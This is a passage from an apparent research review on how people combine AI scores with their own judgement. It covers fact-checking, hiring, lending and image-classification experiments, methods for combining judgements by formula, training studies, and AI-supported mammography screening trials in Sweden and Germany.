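The policy in the first row was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than letting people decide everything with the exact score, and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. Almost all of this gain came from selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest. Showing people the score for the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. V is nearly flat between 0.40 and 0.67, so the exact score hardly affects how often people are right in that range.

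The policy without scores also took less of people's time. Averaged over all statements, including those the AI decided, people spent about 16 seconds per statement under that policy and 20 seconds under the one with exact scores. A fact-checking organization might reasonably choose the policy without scores to save that time.

When people made every fact-checking decision, the three-score policy worked as well as the exact scores. The policy is called "Stoplight" because the three scores could be shown as red, yellow and green lights. Three straight pieces approximate V closely, and averaging scores along a straight piece loses no accuracy. Some of the risk assessment tools that judges consult before trial already report a few risk levels instead of a probability.

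### The one clear misprediction

V was less accurate at predicting how people would do without the AI's help. They were right 68.9% of the time, 1.6 points more than predicted, probably because statements the AI is confident about are also somewhat easier for people. V at 0.65 describes statements the AI is fairly unsure about, but people without the AI also receive many easier ones. This is a mild case of the dependence that violates the assumption. As a result, the method overestimated the benefit of showing people the scores. When people made all the decisions, the benefit was 3.5 points, not the predicted 6.2.

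The main result seems to hold despite the error. If easy statements explain the error, people should still do better when they know which statements the AI is confident about, so full disclosure remains the best policy for the cases left to them.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also fitted a formula that classifies each statement from the AI score and the probability a participant reported after seeing that score. This optimal classifier was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the best policy they tested, so replacing that policy with the formula would have improved accuracy very little in this experiment.

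Across the two stages, people who saw the exact scores were right 73.26% of the time, while the classifier was right 75.32% of the time. So at least 2.06 points of people's 26.74% error rate, or 7.7% of their mistakes, came from combining the score and their own information incorrectly. The true share may be larger, because people may know things that their reported probabilities don't reveal.

### Overconfidence or distrust of the AI

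V shows that the fact-checkers relied too little on confident AI scores, but not why. They may have distrusted the AI, or they may have trusted it about the right amount and put too much faith in their own information. Either mistake gives the AI too little weight relative to the person and could produce the same V.

The participants were overconfident. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. Those who hadn't looked anything up were the most overconfident.

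To separate the two explanations, the researchers first worked out what people knew on their own. They used the policy under which people saw no AI scores, and checked how often statements were true at each probability people reported. This gave them the strength of people's private signals, which they adjusted for the effort people made and for the AI score. They then matched reports to private signals by rank. For example, they assumed that among statements with an AI score of 0.4, the median report came from people with the median private signal. Repeating this at every rank and score showed how people combined a signal and a score into a report, which the researchers compared with the correct combination.

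People reacted far too strongly to their own signals and slightly too weakly to the AI. Combining the two correctly would have raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Correcting only their overconfidence in their own signals would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only their reaction to the AI would have raised it by 0.1 points.

The radiologists seem to have made a different mistake from the fact-checkers. In Grether's equation, where the correct weights are both 1, the fact-checkers gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's evidence 0.8. The radiologists' weights were roughly 0.9 and 0.3, which suggests that they weighted their own evidence about right and, as Agarwal and colleagues conclude, underweighted the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves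 but are more open to advice.

This is only a hypothesis, because the two groups also differed in their task, their AI and how much information they had that the AI lacked. Recalibrating the radiologists' reports also made their two weights nearly equal. The researchers didn't register the fact-checking analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines the two sources in the same way. Still, if the result is right, persuading fact-checkers to trust the AI more would do little good.

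### Exaggerating the score

If people underuse confident scores, a designer might be tempted to exaggerate them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculated the best way to exaggerate for a designer who believes people will always take the scores at face value. The AI would report 1 whenever its real score was at least 0.75, and 0 whenever it was 0.32 or less. The designer would expect 74.7% accuracy, almost as high as with the best policy that uses automation.

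But people would eventually notice that many of the predictions the AI reported as certain were wrong. Once they had learned what each reported number meant, the exaggerated scores would just be a coarser version of the honest ones. Accuracy would then be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% that the honest scores gave in July. These are calculations, not experimental results, and they don't show how quickly people would learn. Exaggerating may bring a temporary improvement, but in this case it would later reduce accuracy slightly.

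### When help makes people work less

The fact-checkers worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement with a score of 1 than on one with a score of 0.5. Showing them the scores reduced the average time per statement from about 48 to 45 seconds and the use of outside sources from 69% to 63% of statements.

People's own information got only slightly worse when they put in less effort. The clearest effect was on statements with a score below 0.25, where the chance that their information pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points. Over all statements, that chance barely changed. It is also partly sensible for people to put less effort into statements the AI is confident about, since there is less left to find out.

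Effort matters more in Dell'Acqua's theory in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Suppose a recruiter can always find the right answer by checking an application carefully, but avoiding that effort is worth a tenth of a right answer to the recruiter. Checking is then worth 100% minus 10%, or 90%. If the AI is 85% sure, following it gives only an 85% chance of being right, so the recruiter checks. If a better AI is 92% sure, the recruiter follows it without checking, and accuracy falls from 100% to 92%, returning to 100% only if the AI becomes perfect.

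This is how V can fail to be convex. Suppose an AI gives half the applications a score of 0.78 and the other half 0.92. If the recruiter sees the exact scores, they check only the first half, so accuracy is 100% for that half and 92% for the other, or 96% overall. If the AI reports the average of 0.85 for every application, the recruiter checks them all and is always right. Hiding the exact scores gives the firm better decisions, although the recruiter has to do more work.

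To test the theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to review 44 job applications and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured people's mathematical ability, so Dell'Acqua could check the recruiters' decisions. Some recruiters worked without AI, and the others received recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. They knew how accurate their AI was and had a practice round with feedback.

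The recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI, followed the AI less often and made better assessments. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point measure that took account of the recruiters' confidence, but smaller and less certain when only the yes-or-no decision counted. More experienced recruiters drove the effect. They did better than less experienced recruiters when using the 75% AI, but worse when using either of the two more accurate AIs.

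In this experiment, recruiters with any of the three AIs did better on average than recruiters without one, although the results are evidence that a better AI can help less than a worse one. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence* that correctly reports worse decisions with high-quality AI than with low-quality AI, but wrongly reports that they were also worse than decisions made with no AI.

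This also doesn't mean that a firm should buy a worse AI. The firm could keep the better one, let it decide the cases where it is nearly certain, and show recruiters less detail for the others. The experiment didn't test this option, since it varied the AI's quality but not how much of its assessment recruiters saw.

### When a yes or no works better

The strongest evidence for showing less comes from lending. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, study what happens when an AI reports only whether its score is above a threshold. Suppose a loan officer should approve an applicant if the AI puts the chance of repayment above 50%. The officer gives the AI too little weight and approves applicants who look doubtful on paper only if they score at least 65%. With exact scores, the officer wrongly rejects a doubtful-looking applicant who scores 55%. If the AI reports only that the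 score is above 50%, and such scores average 75%, the officer approves the applicant because that average is above the 65% cutoff.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that, under fairly mild conditions, some yes-or-no message would always beat the exact score for an officer who incorrectly combines the AI's assessment with their own, if the designer knew what the officer had concluded from the application. In practice the designer doesn't know this and has to choose one threshold for everybody. The best threshold is roughly the point where the AI alone would switch from rejecting to approving, provided that small changes in the threshold hardly affect who follows the message and that the officers who follow it have seen applications that are typical on the whole.

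They tested the idea on 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists judged real past applications for which the researchers knew whether the applicant had repaid on time. Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions:

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The application only | 68% |
| The application and the exact AI score | 70% |
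| The application and whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| The application and whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| The application and whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The threshold of 50, which the theory recommends, gave clearly better results than the exact score. It also cut decision time by about 7%, or three seconds per application. Thresholds of 30 and 70 used the same simple yes-or-no wording but didn't help, so the wording alone can't explain the improvement.

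Approving everybody would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI's exact score would have been right 82% of the time. The AI had access to everything in the applications the specialists saw, so they had no useful information to add and would have done best by copying it. The yes-or-no message helped by getting them to copy the AI more closely, and full automation would have gained another eight percentage points. Lenders may still want a person to decide, partly because they are legally responsible for the decision and have to be able to explain it.

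The fact-checkers did have useful information of their own, which probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found something similar to the lending result when they changed the goal to getting people to agree with the AI as often as possible, whether or not it is right. The curve for fact-checkers is then no longer convex, and the best message is a yes or no with the cutoff score just above 0.5. A coarse message is good at getting people to defer, which is an advantage only if they should defer.

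The choice is harder with radiologists. Unlike the loan specialists, they have useful information, but it overlaps with the AI's much more than the fact-checkers' did. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that such overlap violates the assumption behind V. A hospital therefore can't rely on a V estimated from exact scores to predict how radiologists would respond to a yes or no from the AI.

Uncertain scores made radiologists less accurate, but a hospital would have to test whether hiding only those scores helps. If the hospital always shows confident scores, radiologists can infer from a missing score that the AI is unsure. They might then behave differently from those in the experiment, who knew nothing about the score when they didn't see it.

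People also differ in what they want to see. When the loan specialists could choose, 69 asked for the exact score, 45 for a yes or no, and 35 for no AI. About half of those who had done best with a yes-or-no message chose the exact score, so people don't always choose the version that helps them most. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing the message for each specialist based on that specialist's past decisions would raise accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a second experiment to study such personal adjustments.

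### What a better AI leaves for people

GPT-4o is now an old model. If V describes people and doesn't depend on which AI produces the scores, researchers can replace GPT-4o's scores with those of a newer model and calculate the best policy again without recruiting anyone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements:

| | GPT-4o without web search | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
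|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the exact score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people under the best policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people still classify about one statement in seven, but they add much less accuracy than they do with GPT-4o. Before rounding, the best policy beats full automation by 2.3 percentage points with GPT-4o and by only about 0.4 points with Sol. Most of the statements Sol leaves to people have scores near 0.33 or 0.69, where people are barely more accurate than the AI. At a gain of 0.4 points, people have to check about 35 of every 250 statements to get one more correct answer.

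Even this may overestimate people. Participants in 2024 could look things up, which GPT-4o could not. If Sol has already searched the web and is still unsure, people who run the same searches may not do as well as V predicts. Sol's error rate may also be overstated, because 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes the researchers checked had a wrong or ambiguous label. If that proportion holds, the real rate is closer to 5% than to 14%. Stronger models have since appeared, so the share of statements worth leaving to people is probably smaller now.

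The downside of requiring people to make every decision has also grown. People who saw the AI's exact scores were predicted to do slightly better than the AI alone when it was GPT-4o, but 3.4 points worse when it was Sol.

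## Combining by formula, and helping people combine better

A person who sees an AI score before deciding has to combine it with their own information in their head, and both the radiologists and the fact-checkers made mistakes at this step. A hospital could instead have the radiologist read the X-ray without seeing the score and report a judgement, then use a statistical model to combine that judgement with the score. Alternatively, the radiologist could keep the decision, and the hospital could make it easier to combine the information by changing what the AI communicates or by training radiologists.

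### A model of two imperfect judges

The logistic regression behind the radiology benchmark requires a probability from the person. Outside experiments, people more often give an answer and say how sure they are. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, developed the formula for a person who gives only a label, and Nalisnick and colleagues later examined it. The formula assumes that the person's label and the model's prediction are independent given the true class. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, dropped that assumption and also used how confident the person was in their answer.

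Their model describes how the person's and the AI's reports arise, and they use it to infer the true class from those reports. Suppose a distorted photograph shows a bear, and there are 16 possible labels. The person and the AI each have a hidden score for how well each label seems to fit. The true label scores higher on average than the others, and the gap is larger for a better judge. The scores also vary at random, and the person's variation is correlated with the AI's. If the distortion makes the bear look like a dog to the person, it may do the same for the AI. A correlation of zero would mean conditional independence.

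The model then turns the scores into probabilities. The AI reports its probabilities for all 16 labels, but the person's probabilities stay hidden. The person picks one label, usually the one with the highest probability, and rates their confidence as low, medium or high. The model includes some noise in both steps, because people don't always choose their best guess or use the ratings consistently.

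The researchers fit the model using photographs whose true class they know, along with both sets of reports on them. The model estimates how good each judge is, how strongly the judges' scores are correlated, and what people mean by "medium" or "high". It can then use the reports on a new photograph to calculate the probability of each label.

### Why a different kind of judge helps

Steyvers and colleagues also derive how accurate a pair of judges should be. Call a judge's strength the gap in their scores divided by the random spread. For two equally strong judges,

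strength of the pair = strength of one × √(2 / (1 + correlation))

The researchers estimated a correlation of about 0.7 between two people and about 0.4 between a person and an AI. A second person therefore adds about 8% to the first one's strength, and an equally good AI adds about 20%. In a yes-or-no task where each judge alone is right 80% of the time, two people together would be right 82% of the time, and a person and an AI together 84%. If the person and the AI were uncorrelated, they would be right 88% of the time.

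The AI has to be about as good as the person for this to work. In the same example, an AI that is right 65% of the time would add almost nothing. It would have to be right about 75% of the time to be a better partner than a second person. If two AIs also have a correlation of 0.7, then once they are right more than about 86% of the time, a second AI is a better partner for the first than the person is. Steyvers and colleagues found a similarly narrow band in 320 comparisons with AIs of varying quality.

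The data came from 145 people, who each classified 200 photographs, and from five neural networks that the researchers trained to different degrees. With the most distorted photographs, the full model was right 74.8% of the time. Ignoring people's confidence ratings lowered this to 73.8%, and ignoring the AI's probabilities lowered it to 70.1%. Asking people how sure they are takes little effort, so it's probably worth doing even for a gain of one percentage point.

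In this experiment, the people and the AI saw the same photographs, so people could help only by interpreting them differently. A radiologist who knows a patient's history might add more. But formulas produced only modest gains in the studies of radiologists and fact-checkers.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) simplifies the Steyvers model, which it describes as computationally demanding and hard to extend, by weighting each judgement by its confidence. Under this approach, people and language models do better together only if more confident judgements are more accurate and the two make different errors. Results from Byun and Wilder on forecasting and from Nalisnick and colleagues on improving AI suggest that the second condition may be hard to meet with current AI.

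### Honest reports, careful reports and known answers

A formula depends on the reports it receives, and people may change their reports once they know how it weights them. Suppose a formula has learned to give radiologists' log-odds a weight of one half. A radiologist who is 80% sure has odds of 4, which the formula converts to 2, or 67%. If they think that's too low, they can report 94%, which the formula will convert to 80%. If everyone did this, the hospital's next update of the formula would halve the weight again, and people would have to exaggerate more. Eventually, most reports would be close to 0 or 100%, and the formula could no longer separate fairly sure radiologists from very sure ones.

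A radiologist would have no reason to exaggerate if they shared the hospital's priorities and their report contained everything they knew. But one who fears a missed pneumonia more than the hospital does might report a higher probability to get the patient treated. Even one who shares the hospital's priorities might have a good reason to exaggerate. If they report 40% based on a cough that isn't in the AI's data, a formula fitted to typical reports of 40% gives the cough too little weight. The hospital could reduce this problem by letting radiologists enter the cough separately. It could also pay them for accurate probabilities, as the radiology experiment did, but a small bonus may matter less to a doctor than what happens to the patient.

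People may also put in less effort. The fact-checkers worked less on statements when they saw that the AI was confident. A radiologist who doesn't see the score can't tell which cases the algorithm is confident about, but may read every X-ray less carefully if they know their report rarely changes the decision. Asking for a report only when it could change the decision would help. Steyvers and colleagues combined people's answers after the experiment, so their results don't show how people would behave if they knew a formula would make the final decision.

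The formula also needs past cases with known answers. Steyvers and colleagues used photographs with established labels and fitted the model to three quarters of them at a time. Few people had classified enough photographs to be modeled separately, so they modeled everyone as equally skilled, which would be a serious simplification for radiologists. Where medicine has no definitive test, the hospital would have to fit the formula to something like the diagnostic standard, which would tune it to match the five experts even when they're wrong. A hospital that starts showing radiologists the scores also stops collecting the unaided reports it needs to update the formula.

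### Who gains from seeing the score

If radiologists still make the final decision, the hospital might show the AI's score only to those who benefit from it. But the 48% of radiologists who did better with the AI aren't necessarily good at using it, because about half would improve by chance even if the AI had no effect.

After Yu and colleagues corrected for chance, the radiologists still differed in how much they gained. In the half who gained more, the average error fell by about 0.5 percentage points, and in the other half it rose by about 0.4. The researchers then tried to use years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools to predict who would gain. Error fell by 0.07 points among the radiologists with higher predicted gains and by 0.09 among the others, so the prediction failed to identify who would gain more. The radiologists did vary in their backgrounds.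 According to Nature Portfolio's *Reporting Summary* (2024) for the study, their experience ranged from one year to 45, and 73 of the 136 who answered the survey had used AI tools before.

Experience also does little to predict how much doctors gain from AI in some other kinds of imaging. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a review of studies on three-dimensional breast X-rays, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* found that junior doctors using AI did worse than senior doctors using AI, after adjusting for the type of scan, but this comparison doesn't show how much either group gained from AI.

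Unaided accuracy didn't reliably predict gains in Yu and colleagues' analysis. The radiologists who were better without AI were generally still better with it.

Martin learns more by looking at accuracy and calibration together. In an online experiment, Caplin, Deming, Martin and colleagues had found that less accurate people gained more from AI, and that among equally accurate people, those whose confidence matched their accuracy gained more. Martin finds the same pattern among the radiologists. In addition to the half-point benefit of better calibration mentioned earlier, the gain from AI was 0.69 percentage points smaller for each standard deviation increase in unaided accuracy. A radiologist one standard deviation below average in accuracy and one above in calibration would gain about 1.7 points, while one with the opposite profile would lose about 0.7.

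However, the first kind of radiologist is rare. Calibration alone did not predict the gain, and accuracy alone predicted half as much as it did in the joint analysis. These results imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between the two traits, so accurate radiologists also tend to know how accurate they are. Better calibration goes with a larger gain, but higher accuracy goes with a smaller one. A hospital that picked its best-calibrated radiologists would mostly pick accurate ones, who have less to gain.

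The evidence is also fragile. Martin didn't register the analysis in advance. In readings done with the patient's history, which radiologists normally have, the link between calibration and gains is about half as strong and no longer statistically significant. Neither trait is a significant predictor among the 140 radiologists on a list supplied with Yu and colleagues' data. For now, it seems more practical to follow Yu and colleagues' advice that a hospital test each radiologist with and without the AI on cases like its own before deciding who gets it.

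### Recommendations for the cases where people need help

An AI can also be designed around what the person is likely to get right without it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this with 1,083 people in a hiring game. Each person saw 25 imaginary applicants and decided whether to hire each one. The person knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. All of the engineering applicants were good hires, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Decisions based on the job alone or the personality type alone could be right at most 76% of the time.

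Suppose ten applicants share a personality type. Six are engineers, all of them good, and only one of the other four is good. The obvious algorithm recommends hiring when most applicants of a type are good, so it recommends hiring here, where seven of the ten are. The person already knows to hire the engineers, so the recommendation can affect only the other four, and it is wrong for three of them. A complementary algorithm ignores the engineers and recommends against hiring.

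The researchers compared this algorithm with the obvious one and with two that sometimes gave no recommendation:

| What the algorithm recommended | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.5% |
| The best guess for all applicants of the type | 76.2% |
| The same, but only where it should beat the person's own judgement | 78.8% |
| The best guess for sales and communications applicants of the type | 81.6% |
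| The same, but only where it should beat the person's own judgement | 80.1% |

With the obvious algorithm, people did no better than the algorithm alone. With each of the other three, they did better than either people alone or the algorithm alone, so the design achieved complementarity. People went against the complementary recommendations more often than the obvious ones (26% vs. 20% of the time), and they were usually right to do so when the applicant was an engineer.

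People still fell far short of the 96% accuracy, or one mistake in 25, that a perfect decision-maker would achieve with the recommendations in the last row. The simpler complementary algorithm worked at least as well in practice. The benefits were clearer among people who had correctly answered questions about how their algorithm worked. Of the 961 people who received recommendations, 376 had got at least one of these questions wrong.

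This setting was easy for the designers because they knew exactly what people knew. For situations where designers don't know this, McLaughlin and Spiess propose learning from people's past mistakes. For example, 100 patients might look the same to an AI. Radiologists working alone treat 60 of them, 54 of whom have the disease, and leave 40 untreated, eight of whom have it. Because 62% of all the patients have the disease, an ordinary AI would recommend treatment. If the radiologists always followed that recommendation, they would make 38 errors instead of 14. Only 20% of the patients they left untreated have the disease, compared with 90% of those they treated. Reversing the decisions for either group would add errors, so it is best to make no recommendation. The method recommends treatment only when enough of the untreated patients need it.

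The method requires a record of what the radiologists decided and what turned out to be true, but not of what they knew. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that it gives the best guaranteed result under a few assumptions. The most important is that people are at least as likely to follow a recommendation when their own decision would have been wrong as when it would have been right. That seems reasonable for the hiring game, but radiologists who ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own might violate it. The selective-labels problem also applies, because the hospital has to know which untreated patients were ill. If it doesn't know, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving different recommendations at random and comparing the results.

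### Pointing to facts instead of giving a score

In a more radical design, the AI selects a few facts from the patient's record for the doctor to look at, instead of giving a score or recommendation. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, argue that doctors can check such facts and combine them with what they already know more easily than they could with a single number.

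How well this works depends on what people infer about the facts the AI leaves out. Suppose it highlights three of a patient's 40 test results. A naive doctor, in Guo and Spiess's terms, assumes the rest are typical for a patient with those three results. A sophisticated doctor also reasons that the AI would have highlighted an alarming kidney result, so the kidneys are probably fine. The best selection for sophisticated readers can badly mislead naive ones and is sometimes impractical to compute. Guo and Spiess therefore favor simple selections that work for naive readers.

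They tried this in a simulation with 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. A simulated naive reader had to estimate each home's value and its other characteristics. With an error of 1 when the reader saw nothing, the results were:

| Facts shown | Same facts for every home | Facts chosen for each home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

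Ten well-chosen facts about a home led the reader to a better estimate of its value than all 43 did, because some of the others pulled the estimate in the wrong direction. But the algorithm had access to each home's value when it chose the facts, even though it couldn't reveal it. A hospital's AI doesn't have the diagnosis, so its selections would probably help much less. The simulation also had no human participants.

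The designer usually doesn't know what private information a doctor has. Guo and Spiess prove that if the doctor is sophisticated, the designer can choose the facts to highlight as if the doctor knew nothing else. Private information can then only reduce the doctor's average squared error, so the error calculated for a doctor without it is a worst case, and no other selection has a better worst case. The logic is the same as in Blackwell's result. The selection may still be wasteful, for example if it highlights a cough that the doctor has just heard.

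The guarantee doesn't extend to naive doctors. They misjudge how the highlighted facts relate to everything else, so additional private information could make their estimates worse. The radiologists made a similar mistake when they tended to treat the AI score as independent of their own information, so it is risky to assume they would be sophisticated readers.

A hospital could also keep using the score and tell people what information the algorithm used. Guo and Spiess cite a 2025 study by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, which found that showing people which features an algorithm uses reduces their tendency to weigh its advice naively when they have private information. A radiologist who knows that the AI never saw the patient's history has a better idea of what to add. But telling people can't be enough on its own, because the radiologists in the experiment had to answer a question about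 this before they started.

### Training people

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, reports that adding friction to slow people down reduced their overreliance on AI recommendations, although they liked the system less. Such friction is unlikely to help radiologists who already give the AI too little weight.

Training could try to improve people's knowledge of their own accuracy. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports a preregistered trial with 300 novices who judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images and saw the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's assessment after each one instead. Finally, they judged new images with no help.

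The AI was right about 94% of the time, and all the participants knew this. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the labels. At the start, people in all three groups were far too confident, with a typical gap of about 25 percentage points between the probabilities they gave and how often they were right. Only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities improved, and its gap fell to about 20 points.

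Accuracy rose by three or four points in every group, with no clear difference between them. The people who became better calibrated did so by becoming less sure about all the cells, not by learning which ones were hard to judge. The trial lasted a single session, so it doesn't show whether the improvement lasts. It also tested people without the AI, so it doesn't show whether they became better at combining the AI's score with their own judgement. Nor did it teach people to allow for overlap, which the radiologists' mistakes suggest is the more important skill.

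Practice with an AI doesn't necessarily teach people to do the work better themselves. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers in which AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. On a later task without AI, the juniors showed no average gain.

Someone who combines a score with their own information needs that score to be calibrated, but people in the blood cell trial learned nothing about their own accuracy from the calibrated version. A hospital could use the cautious version in training and the calibrated one with patients, as long as it tells people which one they're seeing.

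## Results in clinical practice and across other tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments that did not affect anyone's care. Some of the largest studies of AI in real use are in breast cancer screening. In European programs, two radiologists usually read each mammogram (breast X-ray). They discuss doubtful cases at a consensus meeting and recall women with suspicious findings for more tests, such as a biopsy, to find out whether they have cancer.

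### A randomized trial in Sweden

The MASAI trial compared standard double reading with reading supported by an AI system called Transpara. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,915 women randomly assigned to one of the two methods in 2021 and 2022.

Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. The scale is designed to put about a tenth of mammograms at each score, so the scores aren't probabilities. One radiologist read each mammogram with a score of 1 to 9, about 92% of the total, and two radiologists read each one with a score of 10, about 7%. The few mammograms without a score got standard double reading.

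The AI decided no case alone, and the radiologists could see its score while they read. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to display the marks only at the end of their reading. In roughly the riskiest 1% of cases, they were supposed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of this group.

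| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers per woman and required 44% fewer readings, with almost the same number of false positives. This fits the idea of getting second opinions only for selected cases, which Raghu and colleagues tested on eye photographs.

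Finding more cancers doesn't help anyone if the extra ones would never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it didn't establish a reduction.

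Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The rates in the table correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so the sensitivity with AI is 338 / (338 + 82). Sensitivity rises whenever screening detects more cancers, even if just as many appear later. With 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two thirds of the improvement doesn't depend on interval cancers becoming rarer. Some of the extra cancers may have been early ones that a later screening would have found, and others might never have caused symptoms. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial measured neither breast cancer deaths nor overdiagnosis.

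The trial also can't show how well the radiologists combined the AI score with their own reading, because several things changed at once in the AI group. It had fewer readings, visible scores, marks on the images and a special instruction for the riskiest cases. The trial had no group with one radiologist and no AI, or with the AI alone.

The radiologists filtered out many of the AI's false alarms. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have meant 3,800 recalls, more than three times the 1,110 they made. A stricter cutoff would have reduced that number, but nobody knows how many cancers the AI alone would then have found. The radiologists also recalled 169 women in the AI group because of symptoms the women had reported, which the AI was not given.

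The advantage of AI grew during the trial, with detection about 20% higher among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher overall. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have become used to reading with AI and trusted it more, although the change could also be due to chance.

### Alerts in the German program

In PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, two radiologists still read every mammogram, so the AI did not decide any cases or reduce the number of readings. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, counted a mammogram as AI-supported if at least one of the two radiologists used the AI's viewing software. For most of these mammograms, only one radiologist used it.

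The AI came from Vara, a Berlin company that employs some of the study's authors. It gave radiologists an assessment only when it was confident. Before they started reading, it tagged about 57% of mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only if the radiologist judged the mammogram to be normal. The alert gave the location of the suspicious area, and the radiologist could reconsider. The AI gave no assessment for the other mammograms, about 42%.

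The German radiologists therefore never saw uncertain scores, the kind that did harm in the radiology experiment, and they formed their own opinion before an alert could influence it. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and the discovery of 204 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, though the second radiologist might have found some of them. Without follow-up on the rejected alerts, we can't tell whether the 48% acceptance rate was too low or too high.

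Radiologists detected an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled slightly fewer women when using AI, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3 without it.

These estimates rely heavily on a statistical adjustment. The radiologists chose when to use the AI software, and some used it for mammograms it had tagged as normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, so the comparison group contained a larger share of suspicious mammograms. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 6.0 without it, a difference of only 8%. To correct for this, the researchers gave the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. The method passed several checks, including one in which a fake treatment had almost no effect, as expected.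 Still, more than half of the estimated gain comes from the adjustment, which a randomized trial like MASAI doesn't need.

It's also unclear how much the extra detections helped patients. Of the one additional cancer found per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are still confined to a milk duct and may never become dangerous. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues planned to study interval cancers after two to three years of follow-up.

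In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the AI worked as an independent reader and sent every mammogram above a set risk score to the consensus meeting, even if no radiologist had flagged it. This is close to combining by formula, except that people make the final decision. According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers in that study than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

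### When no radiologist looks

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the AI had cleared all the normal-tagged mammograms without anyone reading them. The number of readings would have fallen by 57%. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading, and the recall rate 15% lower.

The main drawback would have been missing the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the 154,891 normal-tagged mammograms in the AI group, or about one in 7,700. The true number of cancers the AI missed is probably higher, because the radiologists may have missed some too. They knew about the tag and may have looked less carefully. In the comparison group, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the AI classified as normal, nearly twice the rate. But the radiologists had chosen which mammograms to read with the AI, so the tag may not have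 caused this difference.

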